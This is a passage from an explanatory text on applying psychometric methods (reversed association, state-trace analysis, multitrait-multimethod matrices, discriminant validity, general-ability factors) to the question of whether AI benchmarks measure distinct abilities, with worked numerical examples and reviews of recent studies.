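| Model 2, correct answers | 92% | 60% |
| Model 1's lead in percentage points | 4 | 20 |
| Model 2's errors for each error by Model 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 1's lead in questions per error | 12.5 | 2.5 |

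Model 1's advantage is much larger on repairing than on finding when measured in percentage points, but equal on both tests when measured by the ratio of errors. It is much larger on finding when measured in questions per error, since Model 1 averages 25 to Model 2's 12.5 on finding and 5 to 2.5 on repairing. All three measures rank the models in the same order on each test, and the scores alone give no reason to think that one of them is the true scale of ability.

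Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) call an interaction "removable" if stretching or compressing the scale can make it vanish. An interaction is nonremovable if one model leads on the first test and the other leads on the second, because stretching a scale changes the size of a lead but not which model has it. This holds even if researchers stretch the two tests' scales differently, as long as they compare the models within each test.

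Knowing the shape of the curve sometimes helps. If each further gain in ability adds less to the score, a lead that is larger where scores are higher is also larger in ability. But benchmark scores often flatten out near both the bottom and the top of the scale, and Loftus found that with such an S-shaped curve only crossovers are safe to interpret. Tests that compare a model's gap with the gaps of other models, such as Crawford and Garthwaite's, also depend on the scale. Their results can indicate an unusual profile, but a crossover is much better evidence that one underlying quantity can't explain the scores.

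### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. Arguments from dissociation also assume that a factor such as an injury can affect one process without affecting the others, which Dunn and Kirsner say most psychologists no longer believe. They propose a criterion for independence that uses only the order of the scores.

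The criterion of reversed association requires one comparison in which the two scores rise together and another in which one score rises while the other falls. The two comparisons may involve different cases.

A single underlying variable cannot produce this pattern if both scores are monotonic functions of it, meaning that neither function changes direction. Call the variable p and the scores x = f(p) and y = g(p). If neither function ever falls as p rises, the reasoning behind Shallice's comparison of two patients applies, and a model that leads on x can't be behind on y. If f never falls but g never rises, a model that leads on x can't also lead on y.

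- Take any two models for which x₂ is greater than x₁.
- Then p₂ must be greater than p₁, because an equal or smaller p could not have produced a higher x.
- Since g never rises, y₂ is no larger than y₁.

If scores on x and y depend on a single variable, and each score only rises or only falls as that variable increases, then only one of two patterns can appear across a set of models. Either the model ahead on x is never behind on y, because both scores change in the same direction, or it is never ahead on y, because they change in opposite directions. When some pairs of models have the same model ahead on both x and y, and other pairs have a different model ahead on each, the scores can't depend on a single variable of this kind, whatever the exact shapes of the curves.

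Three models are enough for an example. On tests A and B, model U scores 40 and 30, V scores 60 and 50, and W scores 70 and 45:

```
Score on B
 50 |                  V
 45 |                        W
 40 |
 35 |
 30 |      U
    +------+-----+-----+-----+---
          40    50    60    70   Score on A
```

Both scores rise from U to V, but from V to W the score on A rises while the score on B falls. If B is plotted against A, a curve through the three points has to go up and then down.

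If researchers can assume that more of the underlying ability never lowers either score, they don't need the third model, U. Kadlec and van Rooij point out in *Beyond Existence* that the crossed pair V and W is then enough to reject a single variable. U matters when researchers don't know in advance whether more of the ability raises or lowers a score. That is likely with measures of propensity, because more capable models might follow harmful instructions more often or less often. A crossed pair would then be consistent with a single variable that raises one score and lowers the other.

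Even a clear reversed association does not show that the two scores are unrelated or which model is better overall. In this example the two scores have a correlation of 0.84, so a model's score on one test is still a good guide to its score on the other. W has the higher average, 57.5 against 55, but a scale that gave more weight to the points between 45 and 50 on test B would put V ahead. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) make a general version of this point in *Buy three but get only two*. They argue that when two factors with two levels each produce three effects, the smallest one is always uninterpretable.

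Reversed association is also open to Chater's objection. Two tasks that share everything except two tiny components can produce a reversed association, because damage to those components creates a second way for scores to vary. The criterion rules out a single variable with monotonic effects, but it doesn't show how much of their processing the tasks share.

### State-trace analysis

Researchers can apply the same idea to many cases at once with state-trace analysis. They plot each case's score on one test against its score on the other, as in the diagram above, and check whether a single curve that always rises, or always falls, could pass through all the points. If it could, one underlying variable is enough to explain the data.

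*Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied the method to claims that people reason in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. In an experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, with or without time pressure. Time pressure made them rely less on logic and more on whether the conclusion was believable. That interaction seemed to require two kinds of thinking. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted the approval rates under time pressure against those without it, the four kinds of argument lay very close to a single rising curve, so people might simply have been judging how strong each argument seemed.

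Real scores contain noise, so some points will stray from the curve by chance. Stephens and colleagues used a test that accounts for this. They first adjusted the data points as little as possible so that all of them lay on a monotonic curve, and measured the size of the adjustment. They then simulated many data sets in which the adjusted points were the true scores and only noise moved the results away from them. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets that fit a monotonic curve at least as badly as the real data do.

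The smallest adjustment that makes U, V and W fit a single variable is to give V and W the same score on B, about 47.5. If each test has 100 questions, noise would often produce a 5-point reversal between two models with equal true scores on B. The p-value is roughly 0.2, so the three models are no reason to reject a single variable. With the same scores on 800 questions per test, the p-value would be about 0.02. A study with many models contains many crossed pairs, some of them due to chance. The simulations allow for this because each one reproduces the whole set of models.

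Most of the reasoning results did not pass this test. Stephens and colleagues ran 16 tests on data from nine papers that supporters of the two-process theory had cited as key evidence. Most of the papers did not report how much individual scores varied, so the researchers tried three plausible values. With the smallest value, 6 of the 16 tests gave significant evidence against a single variable. With either larger value, none of the tests that used an assumed value gave such evidence. They also analyzed 63 data sets on how people learn categories, and most of the evidence for two learning systems disappeared in the same way.

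These negative results show that the published interactions were much weaker evidence than they had seemed. The results leave open whether people have more than one way of reasoning, because a study with few conditions or noisy scores can miss a second variable.

### Two processes that move together

Kadlec and van Rooij showed that a reversed association can occur even when the underlying processes are not functionally independent, that is, when the level of one determines the level of the other. Dunn and Kirsner had believed this was impossible.

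In their counterexample, the score on one task is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, so it rises with each of them. But the second process depends entirely on the first and falls as the first rises: p₂ = −p₁². Writing p for p₁, the score is

p − p²

This rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. Suppose the score on the other task is simply p. At p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the first score is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, while the second is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Both scores rise at first, and then one falls while the other goes on rising. This is a reversed association, although the value of p fixes everything. (Kadlec and van Rooij also require both processes to be zero or more, which −p² is not. Using p₂ = 1 − p² for values of p between 0 and 1 solves this and only adds 1 to the first score.)

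The proof that one variable can't produce a reversed association is still valid, but it doesn't apply here. It assumes that each score moves in only one direction as the variable rises, and the first score doesn't, because p raises it directly and lowers it through the second process.

Something similar could happen in AI if developers gave more capable models more safety training, so that caution rose with skill. Scores on a test of writing exploits might rise from weak to middling models, then fall as the strongest models refused more of the tasks, while scores on a repair test kept rising. The two tests would show a reversed association across the cohort, even though every model's caution could be predicted from its skill.

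Kadlec and van Rooij identify two sets of assumptions under which a reversed association implies independence. In one, each task uses only one process, and any link between the two processes is monotonic. In the other, all the functions, including the one that links the processes, run in the same direction. Neither set is easy to justify for AI models, because their developers change many things at once. Kadlec and van Rooij add that two processes remain distinct even if one determines the other. For a developer who wants to change one without changing the other, the useful evidence comes from breaking the link, for example by training a skilled model to be less cautious.

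### What else a second dimension could be

A second variable is not necessarily a second ability. Stephens and colleagues mention a study of category learning in which the apparent second dimension came from averaging over groups of people who had learned in different ways. In AI scores, a second variable could come from other sources that aren't abilities, and each could explain why W falls behind V on test B.

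W might have refused some of the questions. If B has 100 questions, and W refused 10 and solved half of the other 90, it scores 45%. If we count only the questions it answered, W scores 50%, the same as V, and a single curve again fits all three models. Researchers should report refusals separately, though leaving them out of the score can also mislead if a model refuses mainly the hardest questions.

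Leaked questions could have raised V's score instead. Suppose 10 of B's questions had appeared in V's training data, and V got all 10 right while W got 5. Each model solved 40 of the other 90. The second dimension would then be exposure to the test, and the remedy would be to retest both models on questions written after their training ended.

The answer format could have the same effect. If A is multiple-choice and B requires a patch that an automatic grader can run, W might understand the flaws as well as V but lose 5 points because W formats its patches in a way the grader rejects. Changing the formatting instructions, or having people check the rejected patches, would show whether W is weak at repairing code or at following the grader's format.

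## Discriminant validity and whether tests measure different things

An answer format can distort the scores of a whole cohort as well as those of one model. Campbell and Fiske (1959) faced the same problem with psychological tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and argued that researchers can separate the two only by measuring several traits with each of several methods. They called the resulting table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

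Tests have convergent validity if different methods of measuring one trait agree, and discriminant validity if tests of different traits agree less. A test can therefore fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on remembering names and faces, sense of humor and recognizing mental states, correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of mental alertness. These results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

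### Two abilities in two formats

Suppose researchers test how well models find and repair software flaws, using multiple-choice questions and practical tasks for each ability. The table gives the correlations across models, with each test's reliability in brackets:

| | Finding, choice | Repairing, choice | Finding, practical | Repairing, practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, choice | (0.80) | | | |
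| Repairing, choice | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Finding, practical | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.80) | |
| Repairing, practical | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

- Tests of the same ability in different formats should have a correlation well above zero. Here it is 0.70.
- That correlation should be higher than the one between tests that share neither ability nor format, which is 0.35.
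- It should also be higher than the correlation between tests of different abilities in the same format, which is 0.45.
- The abilities should be related to one another in the same pattern whatever the formats. Checking this takes at least three abilities, because two abilities have only one relation between them.

These tests meet the three criteria that apply. Another set of tests might produce this table instead:

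| | Finding, choice | Repairing, choice | Finding, practical | Repairing, practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Repairing, choice | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Finding, practical | 0.20 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Repairing, practical | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

In the table that fails, the two multiple-choice tests correlate far more strongly with each other than either does with the practical test of the same ability. The true correlation between finding and repairing is 0.5 in both tables, and chance accounts for 20% of the variance in each score. Ability accounts for 70% of the variance and format for 10% in the table that passes, compared with 20% and 60% in the table that fails.

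If a researcher had only the two multiple-choice tests from the failing set, their correlation of 0.70 would wrongly suggest that finding and repairing are nearly the same ability. If the researcher had only the multiple-choice test of finding and the practical test of repairing, their correlation of 0.10 would wrongly suggest that the two abilities are almost independent.

Real tests often fall between these extremes. Campbell and Fiske report a study that tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, each with verbal and pictorial questions. Tests of the same subject in different formats had correlations of 0.61 and 0.51, higher than the 0.49 and 0.45 for tests that shared neither. But the correlations were higher still for tests of different subjects in the same format, at 0.63 and 0.64. One estimate attributed 61% of the systematic variance to something that all four tests shared,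 about a fifth to format and little more than a tenth to subject. The shared part could be practical experience in a workshop, which would help with both subjects, or skill at multiple-choice tests, since all four were multiple-choice. Only tests with less similar formats could show which explanation is right.

With language models, researchers have to decide what counts as a different method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using direct questions, paraphrases and translations to ask about the same thing. A model might explain a Bengali idiom correctly when the question is in English and fail when it is in Bengali. Whether the language is a method or part of the ability depends on what the tester wants to know, a point that Campbell and Fiske made about human tests. Someone who needs an assistant for Bengali speakers would count the language as part of the ability.

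Two methods may also be less different than they seem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a new personality questionnaire with their answers to an established one. Agreement between the two could come from the way models answer questions about themselves, so the study also compared the new questionnaire with ratings of 2,500 responses to prompts designed to elicit behavior. This second comparison showed a gap between self-report and behavior.

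### Correcting for noise

A shared format raises correlations, while noise lowers them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a correction for noise at the start of the 20th century:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If r is 0.55 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.55/√0.42, or 0.85. Two abilities that seemed only moderately related turn out to be hard to tell apart.

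The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, simulated pairs of three-question tests taken by 250 people. When both tests measured the same thing with very noisy questions, their scores had an average correlation of 0.41. When the tests measured different things with a true correlation of 0.7, but the questions were much less noisy, the average was 0.61. A researcher who relied on the raw correlations would conclude that the first two tests measured different things, and that these were more distinct than the things measured by the second two.

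Spearman's correction removes the bias that noise causes, but it can't restore the information lost to noise. The corrected correlations were right on average, but they were typically off by about 0.04 for the good tests and about 0.17 for the noisy ones. Many of the corrected correlations for the noisy tests came out above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation.

The corrected correlation also depends on how researchers estimate reliability, because different methods capture different kinds of error. Running a model twice on the same questions measures how much its answers vary between attempts, but not the luck of getting questions that suit it. Splitting a benchmark's questions into random halves and comparing the scores captures both. An estimate that leaves out a source of error overstates reliability, so the corrected correlation will be too low and the abilities will again look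 more distinct than they are.

Correcting for noise does nothing about format. In the failing table, the correction changes 0.70 to 0.88 and 0.10 to 0.13, and the true value is still 0.5. With a full matrix, researchers can get closer by using the agreement between formats in place of reliability. They multiply the two correlations between tests that share nothing, divide by the product of the two correlations between tests of the same ability, and take the square root:

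√[(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.20)] = 0.5

The passing table gives the same answer, √[(0.35 × 0.35) / (0.70 × 0.70)] = 0.5. For the mechanical and electrical facts, the result is about 0.84. The calculation works only if the formats are unrelated to each other, which is doubtful when every question is multiple-choice. It also requires many models, because correlations as low as 0.10 and 0.20 are very uncertain when few models are tested.

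### How close to 1 is too close

Under Rönkkö and Cho's definition, two tests have discriminant validity if the absolute value of their corrected correlation is low enough for researchers to regard the tests as measuring different things. The correlation doesn't have to be near zero, and they reject zero as a standard because few concepts of interest are independent.

They recommend estimating the correlation with confirmatory factor analysis. This technique fits equations like x = Lf + e to all the questions at once and estimates how closely the latent abilities are related. Researchers then look at the end of the 95% confidence interval that lies closer to 1:

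| Upper limit of the interval | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No problem |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or more | Severe problem |

Using the interval puts the burden of proof on those who say the tests differ. For the corrected correlation of 0.85, if the reliabilities are known exactly, the interval with 40 models runs from about 0.44 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with a single ability. With 400 models, it runs from about 0.74 to 0.95, which excludes a single ability but still indicates a moderate problem with discriminant validity.

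The cutoffs come from what organizational researchers have tended to accept, and Rönkkö and Cho warn against applying them mechanically. They imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below it, each showing zero when the temperature is out of range. Their readings have a correlation of only about 0.45, although both measure temperature. Similarly, an easy benchmark can separate only weak models and a hard one only strong models, so a modest correlation between them is poor evidence that they measure different abilities.

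A popular alternative is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares correlations between individual questions:

HTMT = average correlation between A questions and B questions / √(average correlation among A questions × average correlation among B questions)

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) divides the average correlation between questions on different tests by the geometric mean of the two average correlations between questions on the same test. If the average is 0.28 between the tests and 0.30 and 0.40 within them, the ratio is 0.28/√(0.30 × 0.40), or 0.81. Rönkkö and Cho prove that HTMT is algebraically the same as Spearman's correction for measurement error, using an estimate of reliability that assumes all questions on a test are equally good. When they simulated questions of very uneven quality, HTMT averaged 0.99 for a true correlation of 0.9, so distinct abilities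 could look identical. *HTMT2 an improved criterion for assessing discriminant validity* proposes a version that is more accurate for uneven questions but works only if all the correlations are positive.

Researchers normally calculate the ratio from tests that use a single method, so it can't detect a method effect, even though its name suggests a link to Campbell and Fiske's matrix. A full matrix can detect one, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that the statistical models that estimate traits and methods together often fail to reach a solution. It proposes estimating noise-free correlations first and then applying Campbell and Fiske's original comparisons to them.

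### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of these ideas to AI so far. It tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks cover four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and the other 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The paper grouped benchmarks by what the creators said each one measured.

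They excluded four benchmarks that hardly separated the best models from the median one, and four on which scores depended mainly on following the answer format. The instructions for bAbI, one of the second four, call for a one-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 questions require a route with two steps. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on those questions.

Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' results on each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, with correlations 0.29 lower on average, and some pairs of bias or refusal benchmarks ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. The correlations aren't corrected for noise, which may explain part of the gap. Some safety concepts may also cover several different things,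 so Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as evidence that the benchmarks are bad.

The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly whatever their labels. Excluding summarization, which stood apart, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was no higher than between benchmarks with different labels. A model's rank on a reasoning test therefore predicted its rank on a knowledge test about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning test.

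### One trait or two

Two benchmarks can rank models alike even though models succeed on different kinds of questions. Desai and colleagues therefore also analyzed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each one right or wrong. They used a standard equation for the probability that model m answers question i correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and if ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one version in which a model has a single ability for both and another in which it has a separate ability for each. They then used both versions to predict the 20% of answers they had held back.

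They measured accuracy by the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much accuracy improved with separate abilities:

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
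| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating the tests as measuring separate abilities helped less for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. By both methods, then, the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" did not correspond to two measurable abilities. This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same in language models. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, the tendency of stronger models to do better on most tests, which could hide a real difference. They also capped multiple-choice answers at five tokens (fragments of text), which left no room for reasoning in models that reason only in their visible answers. This may have made the reasoning tests more like knowledge tests.

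Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. Benchmarks for it exist because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests. Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. The correlation was similar (−0.48) when a different language model graded four of the benchmarks. It was negative even though several of the tests come from the same collections of prompts, and a shared format could make their results more alike.

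But a negative correlation is ambiguous evidence for two traits, because a single trait, a general readiness to refuse, would also raise scores on one test and lower them on the other. The single-ability equation can't represent such a trait, because it assumes that more ability always improves the chance of success. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe behavior for this reason before comparing them with capability tests, but they describe no such step for refusal and over-refusal. The improvement of 0.062 may therefore partly reflect one trait that affects the two scores in opposite directions. The rank correlation of −0.42 is better evidence of a second trait because it is far from −1, though noise would account for some of that distance.

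### Format against concept

Few AI benchmarks fit Campbell and Fiske's full design, in which every trait is tested by every method. Tests of bias come close because several of them have separate scores for race and gender. If they measured racial and gender bias, the gender scores from two tests should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one test. Desai and colleagues instead found that scores depended far more on the test than on the bias it was supposed to measure. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same test was 0.72 higher than the average between scores for the same group on different tests.

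They also used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate, across all the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, from whether the pair shared a format or a concept. With three formats (multiple-choice, free answers matched to a key and free answers graded by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. With only two formats, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

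This second regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models graded all but one of the refusal tests in this group and none of the other tests. Comparing language-model grading with other formats is therefore almost the same as comparing refusal tests with reasoning and comprehension tests, which agree with each other anyway. The one refusal test that language models didn't grade, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, resembled other multiple-choice tests more than other refusal tests. That is consistent with an effect of format, but picking the safer of two written answers may also require a different ability from declining a request.

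Desai and colleagues used the same data to check whether individual benchmarks have the right labels. BBQ tests social bias with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

BBQ's accuracy score had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average size of its correlations was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a check on the method, the same comparison was applied to OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, to see whether it could be relabeled as a test of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The difference was −0.52 or lower for each of the three labels, which counts against all of them.

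The result for BBQ matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias result from the 56 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is less clear that BBQ measures reasoning in particular, because other bias tests agree so little with one another that almost any test on which strong models do well might look out of place among them.

Desai and colleagues repeated the main analyses separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and eight of nine results held in both groups. The ninth, the check on OR-Bench, showed an effect in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear with half as many models. A larger difficulty is that benchmark creators often describe what they measure in only a few words. When two "reasoning" tests give conflicting results, one may be faulty, or their creators may have meant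 different things by the word. Some useful measures also combine parts that need not be correlated, such as the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of health in newborn babies.

### Which abilities should be related

A correlation of 0.6 between two tests supports the claim that they measure distinct abilities only if people who think the abilities are the same would have predicted a higher one. Researchers therefore need a theory of how abilities are related before they look at the scores. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a theory a nomological network. It consists of a set of concepts, the relations between them and the observations that would test those relations. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that Campbell and Fiske devised their matrix partly because the network idea didn't include a practical method.

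Freiesleben argues that AI researchers should build the network before the benchmarks. Freiesleben's example is reasoning, for which psychologists have the well-tested Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It arranges human abilities in three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a series of numbers, make up broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor explains why those capabilities are correlated.

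Researchers would write a benchmark for each narrow task and check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree. They would then combine the results into a reasoning score and test whether it correlates with other abilities as the network predicts. For example, reasoning should be positively correlated with working memory and roughly independent of emotional intelligence. This is more demanding than showing that two tests are not perfectly correlated, because a reasoning test can fail by correlating too strongly with one ability or too weakly with another.

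This theory describes human abilities, which may be related as they are because of how brains develop. The same relations need not hold in a system that learned from text. Freiesleben accepts that assuming they do is not trivial and that a network for language models may look different. The defense of starting from the human theory is that people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect what they would expect of a person who reasons well. Starting there ties the word to those expectations and shows where the model does not meet them.

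Some studies suggest that they do fail, because language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Such a mismatch doesn't show whether the tests or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since methods for validating them are still immature. That is reasonable for now, but if researchers always blamed the benchmarks, no result could count against the human theory. A mismatch that persisted across several well-made tests in different formats would be a good reason to change the network.

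The failure to separate reasoning from knowledge raises the same question. Under the human theory, broad capabilities should be correlated, so a high correlation between the two is unsurprising. It is harder to explain why two reasoning tests correlated no more strongly with each other than a reasoning test did with a knowledge test. The benchmarks may each require both abilities, or developers may improve both in each new model.

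Freiesleben also mentions learning a network from data on language models. This avoids borrowing from human psychology, but researchers would then have to test the network's predictions on new models and benchmarks. For example, they might predict that repairing software flaws is more closely related to writing code than finding flaws is, and that this holds for both multiple-choice and practical tests. If neither prediction held, a low correlation between finding and repairing flaws would be much weaker evidence that the two are distinct abilities.

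## General ability and the choice of models

Desai and colleagues may have found that tests of reasoning and knowledge looked alike because stronger models do better on both, as they do on almost any two tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and 131 of the benchmarks correlated positively with one measure of overall strength.

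Developers usually give a new model more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), more data and better training all at once. These help with nearly every task, so a model that scores well on one test tends to score well on others. Spearman found a similar pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed a general factor to explain it. For AI models, the usual measure of general ability is the first principal component, the weighted average of test scores that varies most between models.

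Kearns reviews the early studies of language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models and found one factor, "Artificial General Ability", that accounted for 66% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores of 77 models to three principal components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variance. They used these components to predict how well stronger models would do on harder tasks.

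### One data set, two mistakes

Suppose twelve models, four of each size, take tests of finding, repairing and explaining software flaws. The large models get these scores:

| Large model | Finding | Repairing | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 85 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 65 | 75 | 55 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 75 |

The four medium models have the same scores minus 20 points on every test, and the four small ones have the same scores minus 40. Explaining depends directly on finding, because a model's explaining score is its finding score plus or minus 10. Repairing has no such direct link to finding, because among models of the same size, good and bad finders repair equally well.

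Across all twelve models, finding has a correlation of 0.91 with repairing and 0.86 with explaining. Finding and repairing have no direct link, and their correlation is higher entirely because larger models do better on both tests. The 0.91 is therefore not evidence that finding and repairing are one ability.

Among the four large models, the correlations are zero and 0.45. With so few models, a correlation of 0.45 has a p-value of 0.55, so a researcher who tested only these four would probably miss the real link between finding and explaining. Statisticians call this loss range restriction. If the whole cohort and the subset follow the same straight line with the same scatter around it, the correlation in the subset is

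r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the whole cohort and u is the subset's standard deviation on one test divided by the whole cohort's. The standard deviation of the finding scores is 5 points among the large models and 17.1 among all twelve, so u is 0.29. The formula turns 0.86 into 0.45, which is exactly what happens to finding and explaining.

The formula predicts a correlation of 0.55 between finding and repairing, but the actual correlation is zero. In a study with many large models, a gap like this would be good evidence that model size produced the original correlation.

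### When the correlation changes sign

Choosing a different set of models can even turn a positive correlation into a negative one. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard's benchmarks include MATH, which contains competition math problems, and MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story.

| Cohort | Correlation of MATH and MuSR | After controlling for size |
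|---|---|---|
| 188 selected models | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| All 4,576 models | about +0.5 | +0.32 |

The last figure comes from the 3,502 models of known size. All 15 pairs of the leaderboard's six benchmarks are positively correlated in the full cohort, but six pairs are clearly negatively correlated in the selected cohort.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two cohorts, but their figures don't support this for MATH and MuSR. If size were the main reason, controlling for it should bring the two correlations close together, but the gap only shrinks from about 1.14 to 0.95. Size does seem to explain the negative correlation between MATH and another benchmark, BBH, which goes from −0.21 to −0.02 when size is controlled for. For other pairs, controlling for size makes the correlation more negative.

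Sha and Zhao also mention selection and training style, which are more plausible reasons. The 188 models are those with public scores for each benchmark's parts, and a disproportionate number of them are well known. A model can become well known by excelling at mathematics or at something else, so a group of well-known models will contain few that are mediocre at both.

Selecting models by their average score has a similar effect. In the invented data, two large models each average 70 across finding and repairing. One scores 75 on finding and 65 on repairing, and the other scores the reverse. If two models have the same average on two tests, the one that scores higher on the first must score lower on the second by the same amount.

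In the document-understanding results that Gabburo and colleagues published, scores for locating the parts of a page and for answering questions about tables correlate at +0.65 across all 45 models, but at −0.70 among the eight models that average more than 65 points. This is no evidence that the two skills conflict, because there are only eight models and 78 pairs of tasks to choose from. But comparing only the top models in a ranking is likely to produce apparent trade-offs like this one.

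Sha and Zhao advise people choosing among models of similar size to expect higher MATH scores to go with lower MuSR scores. That advice is based on the selected cohort, and the correlation of +0.32 in the much larger cohort is a good reason to doubt it.

### Subtracting general ability

Researchers often try to remove general ability with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would be related among models with the same value of a third variable, G:

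partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √[(1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²)]

In the invented data, finding and repairing each have a correlation of 0.956 with size. The product of these correlations, 0.91, equals the correlation between finding and repairing, so their partial correlation is zero. The partial correlation between finding and explaining is 0.45. Both results are right because size in this example exactly measures what the models have in common.

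Controlling for a noisy measure of general ability removes only part of its effect. If the measure of size had a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation between finding and repairing would be 0.68. Even with a reliability of 0.95, it would be 0.35, and a researcher might mistake this for a specific link between the two abilities. Parameter count is a much worse measure of general ability than that, since it ignores a model's data and training. In Gabburo and colleagues' study, it explains only 41% of the variance in the models' average scores.

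Using each model's average test score as the control causes the opposite error if the average includes the two tests under comparison. A model's deviations from its own average add up to zero, so if some are positive, others have to be negative. For k tests that are all equally correlated, with equal variances, the remaining correlation between any two is

−1 / (k − 1)

This is −1 for two tests, −0.5 for three, −0.2 for six and −0.08 for thirteen. Researchers who remove general ability this way can therefore find apparent trade-offs that the subtraction created.

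Dropping the first principal component does the same, because that component is the average when all the tests are equally correlated. The component also depends on which tests the researchers included. If eight of ten tests involve programming, it will mostly reflect programming ability, and dropping it will remove much of what any two programming tests have in common.

When Gabburo and colleagues reduced their average correlation from 0.66 to 0.09, they avoided the negative bias by using the average of the remaining tasks as the control. They concluded that the tasks measure separable skills. But suppose that the 13 tests had only one general ability in common and that every correlation was 0.66. The square of each test's correlation with the average of the 11 other tests would be 0.63, and the partial correlation would be

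(0.66 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.08

The observed 0.09 is therefore almost exactly what we would expect from a single general ability. The rest of each score might come from a skill specific to that task, from noise, or from the format. Thirteen noisy tests of one ability would give the same result, so a low partial correlation cannot by itself show that there are thirteen skills.

Other results from the study are better evidence of separate skills, because a single general ability would not explain them. After the researchers controlled for general ability, tasks of the same kind, such as two forms of transcription, still had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for tasks of different kinds. Shuffling the pairs at random produced a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

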